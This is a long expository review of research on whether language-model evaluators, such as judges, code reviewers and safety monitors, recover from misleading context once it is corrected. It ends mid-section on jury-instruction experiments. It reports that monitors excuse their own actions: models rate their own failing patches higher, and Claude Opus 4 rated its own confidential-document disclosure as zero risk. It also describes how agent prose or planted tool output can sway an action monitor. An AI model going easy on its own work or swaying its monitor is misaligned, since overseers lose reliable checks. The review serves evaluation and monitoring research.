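# Can an AI evaluator disregard misleading context once it has been corrected?

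## What it means for an evaluator to be misled and then corrected

Language models now do much of the checking that people used to do. They grade other models' answers, review code for security flaws and monitor software agents for unauthorized actions. A model in any of these roles is an evaluator. It usually sees other text alongside the item it judges, such as a score from an earlier round or a reviewer's remark, and some of that text is wrong or should not affect the verdict. People who run evaluators often discover this late and try to fix it by adding a correction. Courts try the same thing when they order jurors to disregard testimony, as do psychologists when they debrief participants they have deceived. Testing whether a correction works on a language model first requires a definition of success.

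In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked language models to review functions for security vulnerabilities and gave them notes in the style of a static analyzer, a program that inspects code without running it. Some of the notes were fabricated. One function, from the open-source multimedia program gpac, uses a number called pps_id to access memory, and a negative value can send the program outside the memory it is meant to use. A fabricated note claimed that line 12 already checks for negative values, but line 12 contains only "return -1;". The error is visible in the code, but the models often did not check. In many answers they restated the assurance as a fact and moved on to other parts of the code. The model deepseek-chat found 64% of the vulnerable functions with the false assurances, compared with 75% with true notes about the same operations.

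Now suppose that someone tells the model that the note was wrong. The model may clear the function anyway. It may recheck the code, see that nothing stops a negative value, and flag the function. Or it may flag the function only because a bad note makes everything near it look suspicious, which gives the right verdict here but would give the wrong one on sound code. A single verdict cannot distinguish these possibilities, so it has to be compared with the model's clean verdict, the one it gives on the same function when it has never seen the note. The clean verdict is only a reference point and can be a poor one, so an evaluator can recover completely from a misleading note and still be a bad evaluator. With no notes at all, deepseek-chat found 45% of a wider set of 187 vulnerable functions.

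### Judges, monitors and what they read

A judge is an evaluator that scores or compares outputs. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists several forms its verdict may take, including a number, a choice between two answers, a ranking and a written critique. Some judges only read, while others have tools and can run code, query a database or open the files an agent left behind before they decide.

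A monitor watches another AI system's actions or reasoning and flags problems. Many programmers now use one in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where it became standard for new sessions on several subscription plans from August 14, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In the version described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the monitor is a second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, that decides whether to allow an action with real potential for harm before the agent takes it. The monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve an action. It also removes the results that tools return, because an attacker might have planted instructions there. In testing, the monitor did worse when it could read this extra text, though the set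 of real overeager actions held only 52 cases. The remaining text can still mislead the monitor. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognized the danger but mistook something in the session, such as the user's request to clean up a pull request, for consent to the dangerous step.

Withholding text from an evaluator can also make it miss problems. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. But the extra text that helps a monitor catch more can also mislead it. Even with careful design, some evaluators will rely on text they should not have, so how to correct them still matters.

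Anthropic's *Context windows* defines a model's context as all the text the model can reference when it generates a response, including the response itself. Training data is separate. If an evaluator gives two verdicts in the same conversation, the first is part of the context for the second. A correction that comes as a new message also leaves the earlier text in place. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) contrasts this with a symbolic reasoning program, which can exclude a withdrawn premise outright. A language model has to suppress its use of evidence that is still in its context.

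Misleading text can get into a context without any attacker. In many workflows, a model revises its answer until a judge accepts it, and the score from one round stays in the context when the judge grades the next. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, simulated this with 20 texts and eight models. They labeled each text as a revision and attached a random low score from a supposed earlier attempt. Grades on a scale from 0 to 5 fell for seven of the eight models, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, although the texts had not changed.

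Notes from human reviewers and from cheaper first-pass screens can reach an evaluator in the same way. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) added one sentence to a judge's instructions, telling it that a domain expert had already reviewed the agent's work and confidently reached a conclusion, always the opposite of the judge's own. All four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B) had tools to check the work, but the added sentence still overturned up to 40% of their correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. One judge confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 rows of a database as requested, then failed the agent.

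Users can also mislead an evaluator. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models endorse a user's counterargument more readily when it comes as a follow-up message than when they evaluate both positions side by side. The evaluator's own past output can bias it too. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate the same essay as less harmful when it is attributed to them, and that the effect is larger when the essay appears in a previous turn of the conversation.

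### False claims, irrelevant facts and barred facts

Misleading context is text that accompanies the item being evaluated and pushes the evaluator's verdict in the wrong direction. The text may be false, irrelevant, or true and relevant but barred from use, and a correction needs to do something different in each case.

The note about line 12 is a false claim. Here the aim is a verdict that fits the facts, so there is no harm in ending up with a better verdict than the clean one. A false claim about a specific line can have this effect by drawing attention to that line. When Liu and Gao gave deepseek-chat false alarms about functions that programmers had already fixed, it cleared 79% of the functions, compared with 67% when it was given true notes, apparently because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

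Misleading context includes statements that are literally true but lead a reader to a false inference. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had judges check whether answers about internet standards cited documents that newer ones had replaced. They also supplied a record of replacements from which they had deleted half the entries. Of the 24 faulty answers that the deletions affected, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 from the documents alone and 1 with the record. GPT-5.5 went from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9 and the open model Gemma 4 26B from 13 to 0. The judges also caught fewer faulty answers when the record's line read only "no replacement recorded", which was accurate. A correction in such a case has to undo the inference that the document is still in force.

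Some information has no bearing on an answer's quality, whether or not it is true. The standard example is who wrote the answer. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that authorship labels bias judges in both directions. A judge should give the same verdict with the label as without it. Earlier scores are a less clear example, because a genuine earlier score would often be some evidence of quality. Kapetanovic and colleagues drew their scores at random, so the scores carried no information, but the judges had no way of knowing that. The experiment therefore shows that the judges' grades were not independent of the earlier scores, but not that the judges knowingly followed noise.

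Facts an evaluator has been told to ignore are a difficult case, because using them may make its verdict more accurate. When two examiners mark the same script, the second is supposed to ignore the first mark, even though that mark is usually about right, because two independent marks are more useful than two marks where the first influenced the second. In this case, a corrected evaluator succeeds only if it returns to the verdict it would have given without those facts, even if that verdict contains mistakes.

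The same experimental result can count as a success or a failure, depending on the standard. In the work of Brown and colleagues, the conclusion attributed to an expert always contradicted the judge's earlier verdict, so it was true only when the judge had been wrong. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, it turned 18% of the right verdicts wrong and 30% of the wrong verdicts right. Adding a line that told the judge not to defer to any earlier verdict cut these figures to 5% and 12%. Brown and colleagues treat this as a mixed result because the line prevented good corrections as well as bad ones, and they argue for judges that weigh earlier reviews instead of ignoring them. That seems right where earlier reviews are admissible evidence. Where the sole purpose is an independent second opinion, both drops are improvements, and the remaining changes are failures whether or not they made the verdict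 correct.

### Four kinds of correction

A disregard instruction tells the evaluator not to use certain information, without necessarily calling it false. A retraction states that the information is false or withdrawn, but gives no evidence against it. A refutation shows why the claim is false, for instance by quoting a line that contradicts it, or gives the correct information. Removal deletes the misleading text, and the evaluator then judges again without it.

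The possible corrections depend on the kind of misleading context. If a first examiner's mark is accurate but the evaluator is barred from using it, nobody can honestly retract or refute it. The only options are to remove it or to instruct the evaluator to disregard it. The same is true of a truthful label of authorship. All four corrections can be used on a false claim, but a retraction may not persuade a reader who has grounds to trust the original source more than whoever withdraws the claim.

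Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tried versions of all four on seven open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A simulated user pushed a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question over several turns before the correction. The models were answering questions, not evaluating work, but the design is close to what a study of evaluators needs because it compares each corrected answer with the same model's answer in a clean conversation.

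### Measuring what is left of the bias

Residual influence, R, is the share of the original bias that remains after a correction:

R = [Y(exposed, corrected) − Y(unexposed, same correction wording)] / [Y(exposed, uncorrected) − Y(unexposed, uncorrected)]

Y is the evaluator's average score, or the rate at which it flags items. "Exposed" means that the evaluator read the misleading text. The bottom line of the fraction is the original bias: how far the text moved the verdict before anyone corrected it. The top line is the distance that remains afterwards. If R is 0, nothing remains; if R is 1, the correction achieved nothing. A negative value means overcorrection, with the verdict now past the unbiased one on the far side. A value above 1 means that the correction backfired and left the bias larger than before. (Liu and Gao use the word "backfire" differently, for a false note that drives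 the verdict away from what the note claims.)

The second term on the top line needs explaining. It would be simpler to compare the corrected verdict with the plain clean one. But a correction is itself a piece of text, and it can move scores even when there is nothing to correct. Here is an invented example, with average scores out of 5:

| | No correction | With the correction's wording |
|---|---|---|
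| Evaluator never saw the misleading text | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Evaluator saw the misleading text | 3.6 | 4.1 |

The misleading text lowered the evaluator's score from 4.2 to 3.6, and the correction raised it to 4.1. The wording of the correction raises scores by 0.2 even for an evaluator that was never misled, so the corrected score should be compared with 4.4. It falls 0.3 short of that, which means half of the original 0.6-point bias remains. Comparing it with 4.2 instead would suggest that only 17% remains.

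Something very similar happened in one of Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiments. GPT-4.1 gave a summary an average score of 4.245 with a clean prompt and 3.817 when the prompt included a low earlier score. Adding a warning to disregard earlier scores raised the lower average to 4.043, a reduction of more than half in the bias on the simple comparison. But the warning also raised the clean score to 4.500, so R is 1.07 and the warning removed none of the bias. The excess over 1 is well within the uncertainty, so it is not evidence that the warning backfired. This was one model and one text, and other wordings may not affect the clean score. Shnaidman found that a request to reset the conversation, with no pressure beforehand, changed the probability of the wrong answer by only −0.003 in the five combinations of model and dataset where pressure had large aftereffects.

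Shnaidman's measure, the "hysteresis gap", is the probability of the wrong answer after the correction minus its probability in a clean conversation. It is similar to the numerator of R. Dividing it by the original bias makes models easier to compare. After the same request to ignore the user's earlier pressure, about 1% of the original bias remained for Qwen2.5-7B on a test of common misconceptions, and about 80% remained for Mistral-7B on a harder test of general knowledge.

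The choice of baseline matters even more for refutations, because a refutation itself carries information. An evaluator that never saw the false note but reads that line 12 checks nothing is more likely to find the flaw than one that reads only the code. Shnaidman also tried adding trusted evidence that drew on the reference answers, and the probability of the wrong answer fell to 0.055 below its clean level. The same evidence would presumably have lowered the probability in a clean conversation too, so the drop is not necessarily overcorrection. Removing the misleading context avoids this problem because it leaves no wording to control for, so the baseline is the clean verdict.

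### Where the measure fails

R is a ratio, so it becomes meaningless when the original bias is close to zero. In the main experiment of Kapetanovic and colleagues, the earlier score moved Llama-3.1-8B's scores by −0.009 points, with an interval from −0.054 to 0.038. If a correction left a difference of −0.018 points, R would be 2, and with +0.018 it would be −2, though both differences are too small to notice in practice. In such cases, it is better to report the raw differences without R.

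A measured bias can also be small because of the sample used. Liu and Gao first found that false assurances lowered the detection rate of the model qwen-plus by only 1 point, but on a larger set of unseen functions the rate fell by 11 points. The model flagged most functions whatever the notes claimed, so the notes could have little measurable effect on the first set.

The more serious weakness is that R describes averages, and an average can return to normal while individual verdicts stay wrong. Kapetanovic and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify 219 messages from a compliance system, with and without a wrong label from a supposed earlier review. When the prompt also carried a warning to disregard such metadata, accuracy was 74.43% in both conditions, so by that measure the warning worked perfectly. Yet of the 163 messages that the model classified correctly without the wrong label, 7 took on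 that label when it was present, so at least 7 others must have moved from wrong to right. A flag rate that pools faulty and sound items can also hide errors, because a correction may change the evaluator's threshold (how much evidence it needs before it flags an item) without improving its discrimination (its ability to tell faulty items from sound ones). In the study by Shah and colleagues, a warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four judges, but it also brought back false alarms.

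Counting verdicts item by item reveals changes that an average can hide. Shnaidman counts the questions that a model answers correctly in a clean conversation but wrongly after pressure and correction. Under the trusted-evidence condition, these made up 1.8% of all questions, even though average accuracy had risen above its clean level. Some verdicts will change by chance, because a hosted model can give different answers to the same prompt even at its most deterministic setting. Brown and colleagues therefore ran each judge on every item three times with the misleading sentence and three times without it, and compared the majority verdicts.

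## How misleading context moves a verdict and stays in the model

When a reassuring note makes an evaluator miss vulnerabilities, the evaluator may have become more reluctant to flag anything or worse at telling faulty code from sound code. Either change would lower the detection rate. The difference matters because a correction that only makes the evaluator stricter can offset the reluctance but can't improve its ability to tell faulty code from sound code.

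### Threshold and discrimination

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two with a pair of rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of faulty items that the evaluator flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that it flags. Discrimination, d', and the threshold, c, follow from them:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

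The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. The formulas assume that every item gives the evaluator some amount of evidence of a fault, and that these amounts form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for sound items and one for faulty ones. The evaluator flags any item whose evidence is above a cutoff. The distance between the two peaks is d', and c is the cutoff's distance from the midpoint between them. The evaluator is reluctant to flag when c is positive and flags readily when c is negative.

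Take an invented evaluator that flags 80% of faulty items and 20% of sound ones. After it reads a reassuring note, it flags only 69% of the faulty items. What has happened depends on the sound ones:

| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Note raises the threshold | 0.69 | 0.12 | 1.67 | 0.34 |
| Note weakens discrimination | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0 |

In the second row, the evaluator separates good items from bad as well as it did before. If it gives risk scores, its operator can restore the original performance by lowering the score at which an item is flagged. In the third row, no change of cutoff can restore it. A stricter evaluator would catch more faults there, but it would also raise more false alarms than it did at the start.

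### An earlier repair makes a verifier more lenient

The misleading context need not mention the item being judged. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had models check step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. In some conversations, the model had already audited a solution to a different problem and responded to a request to repair it. Control conversations began with an exchange of the same length on another topic. The problem being checked and the instructions were identical in every condition.

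Compared with this control, the earlier audit and repair lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of three models (Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Ministral-3-14B) and five prompt wordings. Compared with no history, c also rose in all 15 combinations, and 13 of those rises remained significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the changes in d' were significant after that correction.

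With no history, for example, Ministral-3-14B flagged 96.9% of the incorrect solutions and 69.1% of the correct ones. After an earlier repair, it flagged 95.7% and 62.6%. By the formulas above, c rose from −1.18 to −1.02, while d' barely changed, from 1.37 to 1.40. The model was less ready to flag solutions after the repair, but still far too ready.

The study cannot rule out a small gain in discrimination, because its test for d' was half as sensitive as its test for c, and 13 of the 15 estimates pointed to an increase in d'. The greater leniency was also useful here. Mazaheri and Mazaheri read 50 of Ministral's false alarms and judged 41 to be simply wrong, including one where the output objected to a step but said its arithmetic was correct. The same shift would do harm in an evaluator that already missed many faults. The shift does not occur in every model. Gemma-4-31B's false-alarm rate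 rose by 1.6 points after an earlier repair, though the researchers had excluded this model because that rate did not respond to explicit requests for leniency or strictness.

The direction of the shift is hard to predict from what the earlier text contains. Ministral's false-alarm rate fell by 5.6 points more when the earlier solution had contained a real error than after an ordinary episode, although finding an error might be expected to make a model look harder for the next one. The other two models showed no consistent difference. If the earlier text has made an evaluator more lenient, a correction that assumes it became harsher may therefore make it more lenient still.

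Reasoning reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. When the two Qwen models could reason before answering, their false-alarm rates without any history fell from 18.5% and 23.2% to about 6%. An earlier repair still lowered these rates by 1.3 and 1.1 points relative to the control, about the same proportion as before. The repair again shifted the response criterion (c) but not sensitivity (d').

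### Authors, framing and earlier verdicts in code review

Much larger shifts appear when the context concerns the item itself. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, asked eight models whether functions were safe or vulnerable, and varied only the sentences around the code. They tested three biases known from human psychology:

- For the halo effect, in which one good impression colors other judgments, they attributed the code to a principal security engineer or to a newly hired junior developer.
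- For framing, they described either the benefits of recognizing safe code or the cost of missing vulnerable code.
- For anchoring, the pull of an earlier value or verdict, they told the model that an automated analysis had marked the code safe or vulnerable.

Each bias also had a second wording. Three of the models were commercial (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.2) and five were open (DeepSeek V3.1, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3 and Qwen3 Coder Next).

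The context shifted the verdicts of all eight models. Between the reassuring and alarming versions, the hit rate (the share of vulnerable functions flagged) differed on average by 33.2% of its neutral-prompt value for framing, 23.5% for anchoring and 18.4% for the halo effect. In the most extreme case, one sentence about the benefits of recognizing safe code cut Llama 3.3's hit rate from 52.2% to 10.6%. The share of sound functions it flagged fell slightly further, from 49.4% to 6.9%. The signal-detection criterion c, which measures reluctance to flag, rose from about 0 to 1.37.

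That pattern held across 48 combinations of model, bias and wording, where a one-point change in the hit rate came with a 0.994-point change in the false-alarm rate. Shahriar and colleagues compare the context to a volume knob that makes a model more or less likely to call code vulnerable.

However, the data are a poor test of whether the context also harms discrimination, because the models were close to guessing even with a neutral prompt and could hardly get worse. With that prompt, Llama 4 Maverick flagged 91.3% of the vulnerable functions and 90.8% of their sound counterparts, for a d' of 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 73.1% and 63.4%, for a d' of 0.27. The required format may have contributed to these low scores, since the models had to answer first and then explain in no more than ten words. The experiment shows that the sentences shifted the threshold, but not how they would affect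 a competent reviewer.

The explanations support the researchers' reading that the context changed the verdict without improving the analysis. GPT 5.2 called nine vulnerable functions safe under a neutral prompt but vulnerable when the prompt named the expert author. A count of correct verdicts would include these as nine more detections, but the model identified the real flaw in only two of the functions. Two more explanations were partly right, and the other five described problems that did not exist.

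The direction of the effect again varied between models. GPT 5.2 flagged 90.3% of the vulnerable functions when told that an earlier analysis had marked the code safe, but only 81.1% when told that it had marked the code vulnerable. Replacing the security engineer with the junior developer seemed to have little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only because opposite changes nearly canceled out. Its verdict changed from safe to vulnerable on 12 vulnerable functions and from vulnerable to safe on 15.

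Second, the context mattered most when the flaw was least visible in the code. Author labels moved detection by an average of 17.0 points for flaws that a reviewer finds only by following the program's logic, such as division by zero, compared with 8.6 points for flaws with a recognizable surface pattern, such as freeing the same memory twice. So a correction may seem to work on obvious flaws only because there was little bias to remove.

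### Monitors that go easier on their own work

Evaluators can become worse at telling good work from bad, and the clearest case involves a model's own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* compares how a model rates the same code patch when a user presents it in a new conversation and when it appears in the model's own turn, where the model has just written it. The tests covered ten models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

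Automated tests had established which patches worked, so the researchers could measure how well the ratings separated good patches from bad. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch was in the model's previous turn, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in the same turn. Under the bell-curve assumptions above, these correspond to d' values of about 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7. The models raised their ratings of failing patches more than their ratings of working ones, which brought the two sets of ratings closer together.

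In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 when it saw the action in a new conversation, but at 0 when the action was its own. Allowing a model more reasoning did not consistently help.

Stating who wrote the patch had little effect. When the patch appeared in a new conversation, average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point out of 10 whether the prompt attributed it to the model, to another model or to nobody. The bias came from the patch's place in the conversation, so an instruction such as "treat this as someone else's work" may not remove it, although the study did not test that correction. Moving the patch into a new conversation avoids the bias. Developers can easily overlook the bias because they often test monitors on a fixed set of patches written by others, and it was much weaker when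 a model rated such patches.

### Why later text cannot rewrite earlier text

Most language models are causal transformers, a design that limits what a correction can do. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's state. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. The model computes a query from each token's state and compares it with a key from every earlier token. The better the match, the more the earlier token's value, which is the information it passes on, contributes to the later token's state.

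"Causal" means that a token can draw only on tokens that come before it. When a model reads the false note that line 12 checks for negative values, the states of those words depend only on the note and the text above it. A correction added twenty lines later does not change those states. It can change only what the model computes from that point on.

When processing later text, a model could in principle ignore the old states and rely on newer ones that reflect the correction. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) tests whether models do this, using garden-path sentences, which lead a reader into one grammatical analysis and then force another. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a reader first thinks the man hunted the deer, until "ran" shows that "the deer" is the subject of a new clause. By then, the model has already computed its states for "the deer"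 under the wrong analysis.

The next step was to see whether the wrong analysis affected a new sentence with different words, such as "While the nurse washed the baby". Ding measured how strongly the model preferred to read "the baby" as the object of "washed" instead of the start of a new clause. One comparison sentence had a comma after "hunted", which prevents the misreading. Because the comma might have an effect of its own, Ding also used sentences with a verb that takes no object, such as "While the man slept the deer ran into the woods", with and without a comma. The trace of the abandoned analysis is then:

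(garden path − "slept" without comma) − (garden path with comma − "slept" with comma)

The trace was positive in all 22 models in this test and averaged 0.72 nats, a natural-log unit for changes in odds. A change of 0.72 nats roughly doubles the odds. For comparison, Ding used a sentence in which the deer really is the object, "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods". The abandoned analysis had 76% as much effect as the genuine one in this sentence.

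To find where the trace came from, Ding used activation patching, in which a researcher replaces some of a model's internal states with states from another run and observes what changes. The experiment went as follows:

1. The model read the garden-path sentence and, separately, the version with the comma.
2. Ding replaced the states of "the deer" in the first run with those from the second, where the deer had been a subject from the start, and recomputed the rest of the sentence.
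3. The model then read the new fragment about the nurse. In one condition, it could draw on the replaced states of "the deer" and the original states of everything else. In another, it drew on the original states of "the deer" and the recomputed states of "ran into the woods".

When Ding replaced the states of "the deer", 37% of the trace remained on average across nine models, and about 1% remained in the two largest, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. When those of the later words were replaced instead, the whole trace remained. When the replacement states of "the deer" came from another run with the same wrong analysis, 70% to 111% of the trace remained in the seven models tested, so replacement itself was not responsible for the loss.

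The models also represented the correct analysis. The states of the later words led them to assign higher probability to further sentences with the corrected structure, and this effect was stronger when "ran" had been less predictable. The old and new readings were thus held at different positions in the context, and both affected later predictions.

### A corrected date keeps its pull

A garden path involves grammar, but an evaluator usually has to discard a claim. Ding also tested plain corrections, using 200 short texts built from ten templates. In one, the model reads "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." and then continues "To confirm, the meeting is on". Seeing the word "Thursday" could alone make the model more likely to produce it, so the control text replaces the withdrawn statement with "The dinner is on Thursday".

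In eight of nine models, the corrected statement raised the log-odds of "Thursday" against "Monday" by 0.6 to 2.3 nats relative to the control, which multiplies the odds by 1.8 to 10. An increase of this size can change the answer only when the two alternatives are already close. If the odds in favor of "Monday" would otherwise be 1,000 to 1, an increase of 2.3 nats for "Thursday" reduces them to about 100 to 1, and the answer is still "Monday".

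The ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved away from the withdrawn value by 2.2 nats. The version without instruction training showed the usual pull toward it, of 1.35 nats, so instruction training may have reversed the effect. Such training does not always reverse it, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still had a pull of 1.79 nats.

Ding then blocked the model's attention to parts of the text, a method other researchers have used to study withdrawn evidence. Blocking the answer's access to the correction strengthened the old value's pull in all nine models, so the correction had been reducing it. The other blocks suggested that the old value reaches the answer by two routes.

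In six models, a withdrawn statement still affected the answer through the text that followed the statement. Blocking the answer's direct access to the statement did not reduce this effect, but blocking access for every later word removed most of it. In Llama-3.2-3B, for example, 110% of the effect remained after the first block and 12% after the second. When the model processed the words in between, including the correction, its representations of them came to include the old value, which then influenced the answer. A correction can therefore pass on the claim it is meant to replace, even if it never repeats that claim.

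In the other three models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the old statement seems to affect the answer directly. Blocking the answer's access to the statement left 16% of the pull in Qwen2.5-7B and 48% in Llama-3.1-70B, and reversed the small pull in Qwen2.5-32B. The evidence for this route is less consistent, because blocking access for every later word should also have removed the pull, but in Qwen2.5-7B 113% of it remained.

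An earlier warning did not solve the problem either. Ding replaced the states of the withdrawn statement with states computed after the label "Mistake:", so that the model had processed those words as an error from the start. In every model that the statement had pulled, at least 72% of the pull remained. This contradicted Ding's prediction, but it fits the finding that much of the influence travels through the words that follow.

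These experiments differ from judging code in several ways. The sentences follow templates, the models are open ones with at most 70 billion parameters, and the measurements are probabilities of the next word. The models also had no chance to reason before answering or go back to the item, as an evaluator can. Even in Ding's study, stronger traces did not correspond to more wrong answers. Models often answered yes when asked whether the man had hunted the deer, but the sentences that most often produced this mistake were not the ones that left the strongest trace in later text. The experiments show that an old claim still influences a model after a correction, but not how often it changes a decision.

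### When the old value wins

In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which context changes the answer. They gave models conversations in which a user revises a preference, such as from visual learning to reading, and then asked for the current preference. The earlier preference was once true, so the user is updating it rather than correcting a falsehood, but the model has a similar task because it must use one statement and ignore another that is still in the conversation.

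When Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered with an old value, they still held the current one internally. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read values from a model's internal state, assigned the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Of the attention Qwen gave to old and current values, the share going to old values was 19 percentage points higher in wrong answers than in correct ones.

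A simplified one-layer model shows how repetition can produce this. Suppose the chance of copying a value equals the attention its position receives. If a context contains three old statements and one current one, and all four match the question equally well, the old ones together get 75% of the attention. With n old statements, the current one must outscore each of them by the natural logarithm of n, about 1.1 when n is 3, to get as much attention as all the old ones combined. In this model, a single correction after several repetitions of a false claim starts at a disadvantage.

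Mentioning the old value again can also make a model return to it, even if the sentence calls the value outdated. Guo and colleagues moved such a sentence closer to the final question in their test conversations, without changing a word. Qwen2.5-7B then gave the old answer 36.7% of the time, up from 14.8%, while GPT-4o never gave it in either arrangement. Many retractions likewise repeat the claim they withdraw, often right before the request for a new verdict.

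The text after the new statement also affects whether the model uses it. In the small model Pythia-160M, the researchers repaired the processing of the update itself by patching in a key from a successful run. This fixed 92.8% of the failures when the question came immediately after the update, but only 8.7% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came in between.

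Earlier information seems to have an advantage over later information in most language models. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports that in all 39 models tested, old information disrupted recall of new information more than new information disrupted recall of old. People memorizing word pairs usually show the opposite pattern. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), accuracy on the latest value fell as the number of overwritten values grew.

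Stronger models handle simple updates much better. In Guo and colleagues' tests with 256 old values in the context, GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Newer models still failed when they had to work out the current state from a long chain of dependent changes. On logs with 2,048 operations, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although both got all 40 right when shown only the final state. Those failures may come from the difficulty of following the chain, so they are weak evidence of whether either model would ignore a single, clearly corrected note.

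### Where anchoring arises in the layers

An irrelevant number can influence an answer even when it isn't offered as a possible answer. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked models questions such as how many fjords Norway has, after asking whether the number was higher or lower than 2,500. Activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed that the anchor's states affected the answer only before the middle layers. From ten questions and this one model, Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow and arises when the model combines neighboring words, before it forms more abstract meanings.

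In a larger study, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) found that the location depends on the model. They began each of 100 factual questions with a sentence about a slot machine stopping at some number, and traced how the number affected the choice between the right answer and the anchor. The important connections were in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B but in the middle and late layers of Qwen2.5-7B. High and low anchors used largely the same connections within a model. Instruction training changed which connections mattered most.

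Ding's patching results show a similar contrast between the same two families. Replacing the states of "the deer" only in the upper half of the layers had no effect on the trace in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it removed more than half of it in Qwen2.5-7B. The tasks are very different, so the agreement may be a coincidence. Still, a repair aimed at particular layers of one model would need to be tested again on another. These experiments used factual questions and grammar, so they don't establish that an earlier score reaches a judge's grade by the same path.

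### Adding a correction and deleting the text

Ding concludes that appending a correction is weaker than removing the corrected text. An appended correction leaves in place the states the model computed from that text, and has to outweigh their influence. Deleting the text and rerunning the model keeps those states from being computed at all, so they can't affect anything that follows. An appended instruction can still help, though. On one of Shnaidman's tests, a simple request to ignore the earlier pressure removed nearly all of the bias in one model.

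Because of the relay route, the model has to reprocess everything after a deleted misleading passage. Models usually store the states of earlier text to avoid recomputing them. Dropping only the passage's stored states would leave those of later words, which may already carry information from it.

Even that fails if the later text repeats the claim in words, as many of the reviews in Liu and Gao's experiment did. If the first review contains the sentence "line 12 rejects negative values", deleting the analyzer's note leaves that sentence in the context for the second review.

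## Instructions to disregard evidence in court

When jurors hear something they should not have heard, the judge can declare a mistrial and start again with a new jury, or instruct the jurors to disregard it. Judges usually give the instruction. Since the 1950s, psychologists have used mock jurors to test how well such instructions work.

American courts give juries two kinds of instruction about evidence, as the law professor David Sklansky explains in *Evidentiary Instructions and the Jury as Other* (2013). An instruction to disregard bars jurors from using a piece of evidence at all. A limiting instruction allows them to use it for one purpose only. If a defendant with a criminal record testifies, for example, jurors may consider the record in deciding whether to believe him, but not as a sign that he committed this crime too.

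The reasons for excluding evidence also differ. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) distinguishes rules that exclude evidence because it tends to mislead from rules that exclude it to serve some other policy. Rules of the second kind protect conversations between clients and lawyers, which may be excellent evidence, because clients would stop being candid if courts could use them. A juror who ignores such evidence as instructed may therefore reach a less accurate verdict, just as the second examiner may give a less accurate mark by ignoring a first mark that is probably right.

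Courts presume that jurors follow instructions to disregard evidence, though many judges doubt that they do. Justice Robert Jackson of the US Supreme Court wrote in 1949 that all practicing lawyers knew the idea to be "unmitigated fiction."

### How researchers test an instruction

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read or watch one of three versions of a fictional trial and then give a verdict. The first version leaves out the disputed evidence. In the second, the judge admits it, and in the third, the judge excludes it and tells the jurors to disregard it. The difference in verdicts between the first two groups is the original bias, and the difference between the first and third is the bias that remains after the instruction.

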